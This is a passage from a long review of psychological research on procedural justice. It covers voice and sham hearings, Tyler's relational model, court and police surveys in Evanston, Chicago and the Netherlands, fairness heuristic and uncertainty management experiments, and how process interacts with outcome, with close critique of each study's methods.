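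The tactic is older than the research on procedural justice. MacCoun quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1952 essay on how con artists "cool the mark out", consoling the victim so that he accepts his loss and goes home quietly. Goffman saw the same thing in the complaint departments of shops. The psychologist Craig Haney argued in 1991 that the American preoccupation with due process draws attention away from large social inequalities. Dennis Fox went further in 1993 and accused psychologists of helping with this by dismissing substantive outcomes too easily and assuming that making authorities more legitimate was a good thing.

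Researchers in the field point out that they raised the danger themselves. In 1986, Tyler and Kathleen McGraw published an article arguing that Americans learn to look for opportunities to speak instead of control over decisions. Tyler has also said that his research describes what makes people defer to authorities and takes no position on whether they should. That is a fair description of the science, but it does little to answer the worry, because the insurance executive could use the findings about what works without the researchers' approval of his plan.

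A more interesting defence is that accepting what one cannot change is often healthy. Psychologists who study coping distinguish between changing one's circumstances and adjusting to them and regard both as necessary. Someone who has lost for good may be better off if a hearing helps her make peace with the loss. This defence works for an honest hearing after a final decision, but much less well for a sham hearing, because the homeowner who thinks the board weighed her arguments may give up an appeal she could have won.

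MacCoun thinks the field has been reluctant to discuss this darker side, and he suggests a way to study it without first deciding which outcomes are just. Researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with what it does. They could ask applicants how much they think a hearing affects the town's decisions, then count how often the board changes its mind after one. He also suggests studying the authorities, to learn whether officials who choose an empty procedure believe in its symbolism or are serving their own interests. The 1990 experiment already includes the first kind of comparison. Students who spoke after the decision had no control over their goal, but they still reported more control than students who had said nothing.

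## Neutrality, respect and trust: Tyler's account

When people think better of an authority for hearing them after it has already decided, they may want something besides influence. Lind and Tyler suggested in their 1988 book that such people want to know where they stand in the group. Their *group-value model* is the main alternative to Thibaut and Walker's instrumental account, and much of the evidence for the model comes from Tyler's surveys of people who had dealt with courts or the police.

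### From treatment to standing

According to the model, people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to, such as a town, a workplace or a country. They want to know whether other members regard them as equals, but they rarely get a direct answer. An authority acts on the group's behalf, so people take its conduct as evidence. If the planning board listens to the homeowner and answers her politely, she can infer that the town regards her as an equal. If the chairman cuts her off, she may infer the opposite, and that could hurt even if she got her permit.

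Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, name three judgments that people rely on. *Neutrality* is people's belief that the authority bases its decisions on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts. *Status recognition*, or respect, is their feeling that the authority has treated them with the dignity due to a full member of the group. *Trust in benevolence* is their belief that the authority considers their needs and tries to be fair.

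In Tyler's account, standing matters in itself, so a hearing can be worth having even when it can't affect the result. For Thibaut and Walker, a respectful hearing that didn't improve the homeowner's chances would have little value.

In 1992 Tyler and Lind extended the argument to obedience in their *relational model*. It holds that people judge their relationship with an authority and the group it represents by how fair the authority's procedures are, and that a good relationship gives them a reason to accept the authority as legitimate. In this model, an official's conduct affects people's judgments of neutrality, respect and trust, which determine how fair they think the procedure is. Perceived fairness then strengthens legitimacy, which leads to compliance.

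Lind and colleagues also tested whether voice works this way. They asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute and rate how it had gone. Students who'd had more voice thought the procedure fairer, and the three relational judgments appeared to account for the link. Trust in benevolence mattered more when a third party was involved. The researchers had expected this, because a mediator or arbitrator gains power over the disputants and might abuse it. However, someone who cared only about the result would also worry about such abuse.

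The same doubt applies to all three judgments. A neutral, well-meaning board is more likely to give the homeowner what she deserves, so she could value these qualities without caring about her standing. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* tested this possibility with Salvadorans and with U.S. residents. The Salvadorans evaluated their government and a procedure for redressing rights violations. Trust, neutrality and standing affected their perceptions of fairness partly through concerns about resources and partly through concerns about relationships. A correlation between respect and fairness therefore doesn't show by itself that people value standing for its own sake.

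Research on how people think the rest of their group sees them offers more specific support. Smith and colleagues (1998) describe a study by Tyler, Peter Degoey and Heather Smith of families, workplaces, a university and the US Supreme Court. In all four settings, people who thought the authority treated people fairly also felt more respected by fellow members. The Supreme Court result is a little suspicious because hardly anyone has met a justice. A generally positive view of the country could produce both answers.

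A better test is whether process matters less to people who don't identify with the authority's group. Several correlational studies, including one by Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), have found that among these people, procedural fairness is less strongly linked to accepting decisions, and outcome favorability is more strongly linked. Self-interest alone does not obviously predict this. But people may also expect an authority from another group to be biased, in which case they have little reason to value a hearing.

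### Sincerity and expected bias

If motives matter, people should care whether an authority means what it says. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies surveyed 102 employed people and found that they judged procedures fairer when they had voice, when the decision-maker justified the decision, and when the justification seemed sincere. An explanation normally comes after the decision, so its sincerity cannot improve the result. But people may more readily believe that a manager is sincere when they have just got what they wanted, and a survey cannot rule this out.

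Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, studied suspicion by giving 128 Swedish university students a sham test that classed all of them as "holistic" thinkers. Each student then did a counting task, supposedly alongside a "detail-focused" student. A supervisor, also detail-focused, would award one of them a bonus prize. Some students read that earlier participants of both styles had found this supervisor unbiased, while others read that holistic participants had found the supervisor biased. The supervisor then either asked for the student's opinion on who should get the prize or expressed no interest in it.

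When the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased, voice lowered students' intention to protest from 4.36 to 2.95 on a seven-point scale, but it made almost no difference when the supervisor had a reputation for bias (3.83 without voice and 3.63 with it). In a vignette experiment with another 128 students, about a manager choosing a project leader, voice made students more willing to accept the decision only if the manager was known never to favor his own department.

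A town whose board has a reputation for favoring old families may therefore gain little by adding hearings. Ståhl and colleagues suspect this is because people expect a biased authority to ignore what they say and don't feel respected by someone who is only pretending to listen. The experiments do not separate these two explanations, so the results fit Thibaut and Walker's theory as well as Tyler's.

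Students' opinion of the manager was an exception in the vignette experiment. Voice improved it by about one point on a seven-point scale, whatever his reputation, even when being asked for their views did not make them more willing to accept his decision.

### The verdict, the judge and the courts

People's opinion of an authority and their acceptance of its decision thus do not always match, as Tyler had already found in a small study of real defendants. For *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* (1984), his team approached people leaving traffic and misdemeanor court in Evanston, Illinois, and later interviewed 121 of them by telephone. The interviewers asked what had happened in the case, how the outcome compared with what the defendants had expected and with what other people got, and whether the outcome and the procedures were fair.

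The outcome figures in the table combine the result itself with the comparisons. The coefficients are standardized.

| Defendants' attitude | Variation explained by outcomes alone | Added by the two fairness ratings | Coefficient for fair outcome | Coefficient for fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 44% | 23% | .48 | .18 (not significant) |
| View of the judge | 30% | 40% | .45 | .41 |
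| View of the courts | 9% | 15% | .12 (not significant) | .38 |

Outcomes explained a good deal of how satisfied defendants were with the result, but much less of what they thought of the court system. Perceived procedural fairness was clearly linked only to their views of the judge and the courts. This is encouraging for authorities that have to disappoint many people, because it suggests that people can lose and still support the institution.

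The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Ratings of outcome fairness and procedural fairness correlated at .77, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a sample of 121. In the analysis of views of the courts, the unstandardized coefficients were .40 for procedural fairness and .12 for outcome fairness, each with a standard error of .18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Tyler's results support the claim that fairness predicted these views better than outcomes did, but they are only weak evidence that procedural fairness mattered more than outcome fairness.

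The stakes were also low. A hundred of the defendants were in traffic court, and two-thirds of those interviewed could have avoided appearing, for instance by paying a fine. Tyler cites work by Anne Heinz in which defendants facing severe sentences judged their trials more by the outcome. Some of the Evanston defendants didn't know they had lost, because judges sometimes ordered people to pay "court costs" without telling them that this meant a conviction. The judges apparently did this to keep defendants from resenting the court.

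Tyler also examined what made the procedures seem fair. When he tested ten features of the trial together, only two clearly predicted procedural fairness: whether the judge had taken enough time over the case (.42) and whether the judge was unbiased (.33). Control over the presentation of evidence, which is central to Thibaut and Walker's theory, had a coefficient of .13, which was not significant. Yet when interviewers asked defendants an open question about what had been fair or unfair, they most often mentioned their opportunity to present evidence. The two results are compatible if people value that opportunity partly as a sign that the judge is taking care. Someone who has had a chance to speak is also more likely to report that the judge took enough time.

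### From fairness to compliance in Chicago

The traffic court study covers only attitudes. Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law* also examines how attitudes relate to behavior, using the 1984 Chicago survey and a second round of interviews a year later with 804 of the same residents. Of these, 291 had recently had dealings with the police or courts in which they had something at stake.

According to Hamilton's (1991) review, *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Tyler argues in his book that people comply mainly because they think the law is morally right and the authorities legitimate. In his account, legitimacy depends heavily on whether the authorities use fair procedures, and people judge procedures mostly by things other than their results, such as the chance to express themselves. Tyler later wrote in *Obeying the Law in America* that he had directly compared morality and legitimacy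 with the perceived risk of punishment, and that both influenced everyday compliance.

In answering Gibson, *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy* cites earlier research that fits the chain. In that research, procedural justice affected attitudes toward the law only through views of the authorities. The measure of compliance is a weak point, though, because the Chicago interviewers had to rely on what people told them about their own behavior, and someone who respects the police may be more reluctant to admit to breaking the law.

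Hamilton thinks the model may apply only to stable and reasonably prosperous democracies. She suggests that when people are short of potatoes, letting them speak freely about the shortage may no longer give the authorities more time. Tyler himself notes that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about unjust distributions rather than unjust procedures.

### Litigants in a Dutch court

Grootelaar and van den Bos (2018), in *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges*, surveyed 483 litigants before and after their hearings at a district court in the Netherlands, one such country. The litigants were appealing traffic fines, facing minor criminal charges, or challenging government agencies, mostly over social security.

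Perceived procedural justice predicted trust in the judge about equally well in all three types of case, with an overall standardized coefficient of .76. Among litigants who already knew their result, adding outcome favorability to the analysis gave coefficients of .63 for procedural justice and .24 for the outcome. As in Evanston, both mattered, but perceived fairness predicted people's views of the judge better. Fairness mattered somewhat more to litigants with unfavorable outcomes, but this interaction explained only an additional 1 percent of the variation and was significant only in the traffic cases.

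The effect of higher stakes is less clear. The paper reports no link between fairness and trust among litigants who had little to lose. But when it divides these same litigants by outcome, it reports strong links for both favorable and unfavorable results, with coefficients of .57 and .95. These findings contradict each other, so the finding about stakes is best left aside. The paper also gives no separate results for defendants with a non-Western background, who may have more reason to doubt that a Dutch court sees them as full members.

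### Cause and effect in one questionnaire

Coefficients as large as .76 are rare in psychology and should prompt some suspicion. Litigants rated the judge's fairness and their trust in the judge on the same form, minutes after the hearing, so anyone who left in a good mood might have rated both highly.

The questions used to measure fairness and trust overlap. The Dutch fairness scale included questions about whether the judge was impartial, competent and professional, and the trust scale included one about whether the judge was reliable. Grootelaar and van den Bos took more care over this than most, and criticized earlier studies for measuring trust with questions about fairness. Their data fit better when they treated fairness and trust as separate, but the two still correlated at .79.

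It is also unclear where trust belongs in the theory. In the relational model, trust in an authority's motives is one of the things that make a procedure seem fair, but in the Dutch study trust is a result of fairness. Other researchers have found the two so hard to distinguish that they merged them. Legitimacy has a similar problem because Tyler's more recent definition includes trust and confidence in the authorities as well as a sense of obligation to obey them. If a survey includes questions about trust under both headings, fairness and legitimacy will correlate even if neither affects the other. Tyler dealt with a simpler case of this in 1984. His scale for views of the judge included two questions about fairness, so he repeated the analysis without them. The fairness ratings then explained 62 percent of the variation instead of 70, which suggests that the two questions had inflated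 the result only slightly.

Outcomes can also affect how people rate the process. In the Swedish bonus experiment, students who got the prize rated their satisfaction with how they had been treated at 5.52, and those who did not rated it at 4.33. The experimenters assigned the prize at random, so the result alone caused this difference, which was larger than the average effect of voice. In Tyler's path analysis, outcomes affected the fairness ratings. He controlled for those ratings when he found that outcomes had no effect on views of the judge, and doing so removed some of the influence of winning and losing. He acknowledges this indirect effect, which means outcomes mattered more in Evanston than the small direct effects suggest.

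The Dutch study offers a partial answer. In it, 186 litigants filled in the form without knowing whether they had won, because judges in administrative cases usually send their decisions weeks later. Fairness predicted trust almost as well in this group (.73) as among litigants who knew the result (.77). Some of those still waiting may have guessed the result from the judge's questions, but the link should have been much weaker among them if outcomes were responsible for most of it.

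This does not address the possibility that people who already trust judges see their conduct as fairer. Tyler himself raised it in 1984, adding that people with favorable attitudes might also behave in court in ways that get them better results. One of the Dutch findings fits the prior-trust explanation rather well. The link between fairness and trust was stronger among litigants who had been to court before (.83) than among first-timers (.60), as one would expect if experienced litigants arrived with a settled opinion of judges. Grootelaar and van den Bos suggest instead that experience gives people a standard for judging the new hearing.

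Some evidence suggests that prior attitudes are not the whole explanation. Casper, in *Having Their Day in Court*, found that criminal defendants, most of them young, black and familiar with the justice system, judged their treatment more by what happened in the case than by their initial stereotypes. But Tyler reports that the most influential part of the case was whether the sentence seemed equitable compared with other people's. So although Casper's study helps to answer the objection about prior trust, it also supports the objection about outcomes.

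Tyler used the second round of the Chicago survey to argue that fair treatment changes perceived legitimacy. His argument relied on comparing people who had started with similar opinions of the police. Suppose two residents thought equally well of the police in 1984 and officers stopped both of them during the following year, but only one says the officer was fair. If that resident now thinks better of the police than the other does, their earlier opinions cannot explain the difference.

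But both residents described the stop and gave their new opinion of the police in the same 1985 interview. If something after the first interview, such as a friend's arrest, made one of them think less of the police, it could have lowered both ratings. The first interview also measured earlier opinions imperfectly. Tyler corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on the model being right. Hamilton points out that several causal models can fit such data equally well, and that the panel models are the most complex in the book and use the smallest samples. She calls them the results most in need of careful replication. Interviewing people more often would help, because researchers could then check whether someone's view of fairness changes before or after their view of legitimacy.

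Grootelaar and van den Bos reply that their correlations agree with experiments on the fair process effect, where the direction of causation is much clearer. Experiments also support the idea that standing matters. Huo, Binning and Molina (2010) cite several in which respect from fellow members led people to think better of their group and made them more willing to work for its goals. These studies cover the early part of Tyler's chain. To show that fair treatment makes people see a real authority as legitimate and obey it, researchers have to change how real officials behave, which they have since done in trials with the police.

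## Fairness as a guide when people are uncertain

The homeowner doesn't know the members of the planning board. She can't see their motives, and she probably has little idea how they decided other people's applications. But she can see how they treat her. According to *fairness heuristic theory*, which Allan Lind, Kees van den Bos and others developed in the 1990s, people use fair treatment as a clue to things they cannot check. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making a judgment without all the facts.)

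### From first impression to settled opinion

According to the theory, people who cooperate with an authority can gain a good deal and also risk being exploited or excluded. Before the homeowner accepts the board's ruling, she would like to know whether she can trust the board, but she usually can't find out. So she judges instead whether the board is treating her fairly, which is easier, and she does it quickly, from whatever information comes first.

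She then relies on this judgment to interpret later events. Suppose the town loses one of her drawings. She will probably think a clerk made a mistake if the chairman listened to her at the hearing, but she may think somebody lost it on purpose if he cut her off. She reconsiders her judgment only when something happens that she cannot reconcile with it.

In Tyler and Lind's relational model, people also treat fair conduct as evidence, but mainly of their standing in the group. In fairness heuristic theory, they use it mainly to judge whether they can safely go along with the authority. The latter theory fits the litigants in the 1993 arbitration study, who could not know how a trial would turn out for them.

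One prediction of the theory is *substitution*, which means that people use the process to judge an outcome when they lack direct evidence about it. A weighted average illustrates the logic:

opinion of the refusal = *w* × direct evidence + (1 − *w*) × impression of the process

Here *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is how heavily the homeowner relies on direct evidence, such as her neighbours' permits. Suppose a hearing improves her impression of the process by 2 points on a seven-point scale. The hearing then improves her opinion of the refusal by only 0.4 points if she knows what her neighbours got and *w* is 0.8, but by 1.6 points if she doesn't know and *w* is 0.2.

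The theory also predicts that early information counts for more than later information. This prediction is more distinctive than substitution, because anyone making sensible use of limited evidence would use the information they have in place of what is missing, but a weighted average of the evidence would be the same in any order. An order effect would suggest that people form an opinion early and fit later facts to it.

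### Not knowing what others received

Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) tested whether people substitute the fairness of a process for missing information about others' outcomes in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know the outcome of others?*. They let some participants, but not others, voice an opinion about a reward. They then told some participants how their reward compared with another person's and told others nothing about it. Having a voice affected people's judgments of their own outcome more when they did not know what the other person had received.

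A follow-up by van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998), *Evaluating Outcomes by Means of the Fair Process Effect*, helps show what kind of information people use in place of the process to judge their outcome. The procedure still strongly affected their views when they knew only that their outcome was better or worse than they had expected, but it had a weaker effect when they knew that their outcome was better or worse than someone else's. This makes sense if people are trying to work out whether they got a fair share. An applicant who expected a permit and didn't get one knows she is disappointed, but she needs to know how other applicants fared to tell whether the town has wronged her.

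People in real disputes often lack this information. A defendant seldom knows the usual fine, and an employee may not know what her colleagues earn. The fair process effect could be large in such cases partly because people have little else by which to judge their outcomes. If so, publishing an authority's past decisions might make its hearings less effective at reconciling people to bad results.

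People who already know an outcome also seem to give procedural fairness less weight when they evaluate the decision-maker. The Dutch court survey does not fit this pattern well, because the link between fairness and trust in the judge was no stronger among litigants still waiting for their result. Perhaps the result affects people's trust in a judge less than it affects their opinion of the result itself.

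### What comes first

*Procedural and Distributive Justice* (van den Bos and colleagues, 1997) reports two experiments, one using written scenarios and the other putting participants through a procedure in a laboratory. The researchers varied whether the procedure was accurate, whether its outcome was favorable, and whether participants learned about the procedure before or after the outcome. Whatever participants learned first had the greater influence on their judgments of fairness.

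This suggests another reason why, in the 1990 experiment on voice, speaking before the decision raised fairness ratings more than speaking after it. The students who spoke afterwards had already heard the bad news, so they may have decided that the experimenter was unfair before they spoke. That experiment alone cannot separate this effect from the effect of having a chance to influence the decision.

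Comparing procedures with outcomes is an imperfect test of whether order matters, because the two may differ in importance for other reasons. Lind, Kray and Thompson (2001), in *Primacy Effects in Justice Judgments*, avoided this by varying when the same unfair act occurred. Participants worked on three tasks in a row, and resource failures delayed their work. A supervisor refused to let some of them explain the problem on the first task, others on the second, and others on the third. A comparison group could explain every time.

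Everyone the supervisor refused had therefore received the same treatment once, and only the timing differed. An early refusal lowered fairness judgments and acceptance of the supervisor's authority more than a late one, but only among participants whom the researchers had led to identify with their work group. Lind and colleagues had predicted that the effect would be stronger in this group, but they found no sign of it among the others, so the result supports a narrower claim than the one about people in general. A town that treats newcomers rudely at first may not be able to make up for it later if they feel they belong there, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same of people who feel like outsiders.

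People who hand out rewards may misjudge how much the process will matter once the outcome is known. In seven studies by Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson, allocators used a fair or an unfair procedure to decide which of two people would get more money. The allocators consistently overestimated how much the fairness of the procedure would affect the receivers' happiness. According to the researchers, they made this mistake because the difference in fairness was more noticeable before the allocation than after it (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2016, *When fairness matters less than we expect*).

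### From one authority to uncertainty in general

In 2002 Lind and van den Bos proposed a broader theory, *uncertainty management theory*. They argued that fairness helps people cope with any kind of uncertainty, including uncertainty unrelated to the authority.

Researchers distinguish *informational uncertainty*, having too little information to make a judgment confidently, from *personal uncertainty*, a sense of doubt or instability about oneself or one's view of the world. Fairness heuristic theory is mostly about informational uncertainty. The homeowner doesn't know whether she can trust the board, and the hearing gives her a clue. Suppose she is also worried that her marriage is failing. A courteous hearing gives her no information about her marriage, but uncertainty management theory predicts that the worry will make her react more strongly to the board's conduct, because personal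 uncertainty is unpleasant and fair treatment makes it easier to bear.

The broader theory thus leaves out much of the original explanation. If fairness reassures people about matters it has no bearing on, it must work partly through their feelings, and better information about the board would not remove the effect.

To test the claim, *Uncertainty management* (van den Bos, 2001) used *priming*, a method in which the researcher brings an idea to mind and then looks for its influence on an apparently unrelated task. Some participants answered two questions about their thoughts and feelings of being uncertain. In three experiments, these participants reacted more strongly to fair and unfair treatment than those who had not answered the questions.

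The method lets researchers assign uncertainty at random, but writing about one's doubts may have other effects. It could put people in a bad mood or make them more attentive to their feelings, and either might make them more sensitive to rudeness. Hulst, Van den Bos and colleagues (2017), in *On the Psychology of Perceived Procedural Justice*, got a similar effect by reminding people of times when they had felt inhibited in public. They suggest that inhibition makes people pause and check what is going on. That may be a related process, but the finding means that a stronger reaction to voice is not specific evidence that people are managing uncertainty.

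In one of their two studies, the reminder made people judge a procedure without voice more harshly, while in the other it made them judge a procedure with voice more favorably. Both count as stronger reactions to the procedure, so both fit the theory. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which of the two would happen.

### Reminders of death

Part of the evidence for uncertainty management comes from research on mortality. In *Toward understanding why fairness matters*, Van den Bos and Miedema (2000) drew on terror management theory, according to which people defend their cultural values partly to cope with their fear of death. The researchers treated this fear as a basic kind of uncertainty and argued from three experiments that thinking about death makes fairness matter more to people.

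Later attempts to repeat related experiments are a reason for caution. In Many Labs 4, a project led by Richard Klein, 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants repeated a 1994 experiment in which thinking about death had made Americans defend their country more strongly. They found no clear effect overall, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the method. Defenders of terror management theory have disputed the analysis.

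The project did not test fairness, so it does not refute van den Bos and Miedema, but it weakens confidence in the method they borrowed. This doubt applies less to the 2001 experiments, because they asked about uncertainty directly, and in five later experiments on reactions to violations of cultural norms, reminders of uncertainty consistently had a bigger effect than reminders of death. But those experiments also relied on asking people to think about something unpleasant.

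### Making students doubt themselves

Maas and van den Bos (2011) tried to avoid this weakness by making people actually uncertain. In their first experiment, 145 students at Utrecht University spent ten minutes pressing keys as circles on a screen turned black. They had been told that most people found the task simple. Everyone then received the same meaningless score, 17.36. Half the students were told this put them among the worst 7 percent, and the other half among the best 7 percent. The experimenter then either asked for their opinions about doing the task again or told them he was not interested.

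Voice explained about 30 percent of the variation in fairness ratings among students who thought they had done badly, and 11 percent among those who thought they had done well. Most of the difference came from students without voice, who judged the procedure more harshly if they thought they had done badly. Students with voice gave similar ratings either way. Maas and van den Bos suggest that the "voice effect" might be better called a "no-voice" effect, which fits the results of the creativity contests.

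However, a student who hears that 93 percent of people beat him at a simple task has received fairly definite bad news. The students in the "uncertain" group rated their uncertainty at only 2.94 on a seven-point scale, against 2.35 in the other group, so on average even they did not agree that they felt uncertain. Maas and van den Bos found that the feedback had no effect on self-esteem, which counts against self-esteem as an alternative explanation. But students told they had done badly also had more reason to care whether they would have to repeat the task, and so to want a say in it.

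The second experiment gives much less support to the theory. In it, 123 students solved brain teasers opposite an actor who either kept pace with them or worked faster. These are the average fairness ratings afterwards, on a seven-point scale:

| | Voice | No voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor worked faster (uncertain) | 5.58 | 4.55 | 1.03 |
| Actor kept pace (certain) | 5.60 | 3.54 | 2.06 |

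Voice made twice as much difference to the students who were supposed to feel certain, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Maas and van den Bos report support for the theory based on a more complicated pattern involving *affect intensity*, which is how strongly a person tends to feel emotions. Emotionally intense students reacted especially badly to having no voice when they were uncertain, but affect intensity did not change the effect of voice among the certain students. Ratings of anger showed a similar pattern.

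This is a three-way interaction, in which the student's temperament changes how uncertainty alters the effect of voice. Such effects are hard to detect reliably. Ansems, van den Bos and Mak later calculated that detecting a small one would require at least 387 participants, and they left out their own three-way analysis because their sample was too small. Maas and van den Bos had predicted their pattern, but their study had 123 students and a *p*-value of .04, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

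### When a fair judge leaves no excuse

People sometimes prefer not to have a reliable clue about their own ability. A rejected job applicant can blame a careless selection process instead of herself (an *external attribution*), but a careful process suggests that she wasn't good enough. Stephen Gilliland found in 1994 that fair selection procedures made successful applicants feel more capable and rejected applicants feel less capable. Van den Bos and colleagues reported in 1999 that people who strongly felt they were being evaluated were more inclined to protest against a bad result after an accurate procedure than after an inaccurate one.

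Ansems, van den Bos and Mak (2023) looked for the same thing in a legal setting. They recruited 239 people with non-Western backgrounds at two shopping centres in Utrecht, expecting some of them to feel negatively evaluated by Dutch society. Participants imagined standing trial for insulting noisy neighbours. In one version, the judge listened, asked questions and acknowledged their anger about the noise. In the other, he interrupted them and seemed to have made up his mind. Both versions ended in a €400 fine.

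| Average rating | Fair hearing | Unfair hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 2.45 |
| Judgment of the fine (1 to 7) | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| Trust in Dutch judges (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Grade for trust in judges (1 to 10) | 6.75 | 6.10 |
| Wish to protest (1 to 7) | 4.69 | 5.43 |

People judged the same fine less harshly after a fair hearing, as substitution would predict. The scenario didn't include what other defendants paid, and few people would have known that the official guideline for such an offence was €150.

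However, these figures exclude six participants whose answers had an unusually strong influence on the result for trust. With them included, neither measure of trust differed significantly between the two hearings. Excluding influential cases can be reasonable, but choosing them by their influence on the effect being tested makes the result less convincing.

Among participants who made few external attributions, a fair hearing raised trust from 4.08 to 5.05. Among those who made many, it made no difference (4.63 and 4.66). Ansems and her colleagues suggest that the fair hearing deprived the second group of an excuse. But the pattern did not appear in participants' grades for their trust in judges, which measure nearly the same thing, or in their wish to protest. It is also unclear why blaming a fine on a rude judge would make someone trust judges more.

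The measure of attribution adds to the doubt. Participants answered those questions after reading about the hearing, and one statement was that they got the ruling because of how the court had treated them. Unsurprisingly, the unfair hearing raised their scores from 3.65 to 4.33. Attribution was therefore partly a result of the procedure, not an independent trait that changes how people respond to it. The study reasonably replicates the fair process effect on opinions of a fine, but it is only weak evidence about when the effect disappears.

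### What other researchers have repeated

Several studies with different methods suggest that uncertainty can strengthen the effect of voice. Most are *conceptual replications*, which test the same idea in a new way. A successful one suggests that the idea is general, but researchers can blame a failed one on the new method, so failures may do little to correct a mistaken theory.

There appears to be no large, preregistered direct replication of the 1997 experiments on substitution and order, or of the 2001 experiments on uncertainty. Van den Bos is an author of nearly all the uncertainty experiments described above. This is no reason to distrust the results, but replications by independent laboratories would help show whether they depend on particular materials or on the Dutch students who usually took part.

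Maas and van den Bos's first experiment also had only 145 participants. Ansems and her colleagues calculated that they needed at least 191 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-way interaction about as large as the one in that experiment. A direct replication should have considerably more than 191, in case the first experiment overestimated the effect. For now, substitution seems more credible than the general claim about uncertainty, because it needs fewer assumptions and the researchers could vary the missing information directly.

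Some evidence also goes against the simplest version of the theory. If people want fairness because an authority might exploit them, they should care about it most when the authority controls much of what they get. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found the reverse in two experiments. Voice had less influence on how people judged the procedure when their outcomes depended heavily on the authority. They suggest that highly dependent people assume the authority may ignore them anyway. A homeowner in that position may badly want reassurance but get little from a hearing because she doesn't believe it is a reliable sign that the authority will listen.

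### How much of the value is intrinsic?

If the homeowner values a hearing only as a clue to whether the refusal is fair, she should stop caring about it once she knows every other permit decision on her street. In the substitution experiments, procedure had a weaker effect when people knew someone else's outcome. The remaining effect might mean that people value fair treatment for its own sake. But it might also reflect remaining uncertainty, because people who know one other person's outcome can still be uncertain about other things, such as how the authority will behave next time.

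The experiments also mostly measured how people judged their outcomes. A homeowner who learns that a board's decision against her was fair might think no better of the decision if she had a hearing, but still resent the board if it denied her one. A study that measured only her opinion of the decision would find no effect of process, even though she cared about the process. So the evidence for substitution shows limits on how much fair treatment improves people's views of an outcome, but doesn't show how much they value fair treatment itself.

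Under uncertainty management theory, a fair process can matter apart from its outcome without being valued for its own sake. If a fair hearing calms someone who is worried about her marriage, it benefits her whatever the board decides and whatever she learns about the decision. But she may value the hearing only as a source of comfort, which she might have found elsewhere. Folger's later work offers a more clearly intrinsic reason. People may care about fair procedures because they think it is morally wrong for an authority to treat anyone unfairly.

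To isolate that reason, an experimenter would have to tell participants what everyone else received, convince them that the decision was correct, and rule out any further dealings with the authority. Participants could also judge the treatment of a stranger, so that their own standing was not at stake. If they still objected to a decision made without a hearing, it would be hard to explain their objection by saying that they valued the hearing only as a clue to something else.

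## When a bad outcome makes the process count for more

The homeowner has little reason to ask how the board reached its decision if it grants her permit, but she will probably want to know why if it refuses. What she learns about the process may then affect how she takes the refusal. Since the late 1970s, researchers have tested this idea by looking for an interaction between process and outcome.

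These invented ratings of support for the board, on a seven-point scale, show the pattern they usually report:

| Invented ratings | No hearing | Hearing | Effect of the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit refused | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Permit granted | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Effect of the permit | +3.0 | +1.5 | |

A regression can express the whole table in one line. Let *H* be 1 for people who had a hearing and 0 for everyone else, and let *P* be 1 for people who got a permit and 0 for everyone else:

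support = 2 + 2*H* + 3*P* − 1.5(*H* × *P*)

The product *H* × *P* equals 1 only for people who had a hearing and got a permit, and its coefficient, −1.5, is the interaction. The effect of a hearing is 2 − 1.5*P*, so the coefficient of 2 for *H* is the effect of a hearing only for people who were refused a permit. The effect of a permit is 3 − 1.5*H*. So when researchers say that process matters most after a bad outcome, and that outcomes matter most after an unfair process, they are describing the same −1.5.

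An interaction like this can come from the rating scale. In LaTour's trial experiment, defendants who won under the least fair procedure averaged 8.83 on one nine-point measure, so a fairer procedure could hardly have raised their ratings. Brockner and Wiesenfeld checked for this ceiling effect in the studies they reviewed and found that people who got good outcomes through unfair procedures rarely gave ratings that high. On another of LaTour's measures, the same defendants averaged only 5.25, and the interaction still appeared. But checking for ceilings doesn't rule out the possibility that a move from 5 to 5.5 reflects as large a change of feeling as a move from 2 to 4.

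### Forty-five samples

The 45 samples in which Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the pattern included laid-off workers queuing for unemployment benefits, employees facing a smoking ban or drug tests, litigants in arbitration, and 106 researchers whose papers a psychology journal had either rejected or returned for revision. Most participants were American, but the pattern also appeared in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples.

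The review is better evidence for the direction of the interaction than for its size, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld counted results instead of averaging the effects in a meta-analysis. They thought the measures, which ranged from theft to commitment to an employer, were too different to combine.

Their main table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. The table alone contains roughly 45 samples, so the figure seems to count only the studies that found an interaction, not all that looked for one. A footnote gives examples of studies that found none on their main measures, including Thibaut and Walker's espionage trial and its 1980 follow-up. It also cites three studies in which outcomes mattered more after a fair procedure. Because these are only examples, readers cannot work out how often the interaction fails to appear.

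The criteria for including a study were also generous. In one unpublished study of 79 workers whose supervisors had disciplined them, the researcher could test 18 interactions, and five were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. A few of the other results in the table narrowly missed the usual significance threshold.

Still, if process and outcome did not interact, chance findings should go in each direction about equally often. Nearly all the significant results went the same way, apart from those on how people evaluated themselves. Selective publication could exaggerate this agreement, although Brockner and Wiesenfeld reduced the problem somewhat by including unpublished data and manuscripts under review.

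Greenberg's 1993 theft experiment is especially useful because it measured behavior. The 102 undergraduates stole most when he had underpaid them and either used a poor measure of their performance or told them about their pay tactlessly. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table lists these interactions between pay and process for theft but none for the students' ratings of fairness, so a study using only a questionnaire might have missed them.

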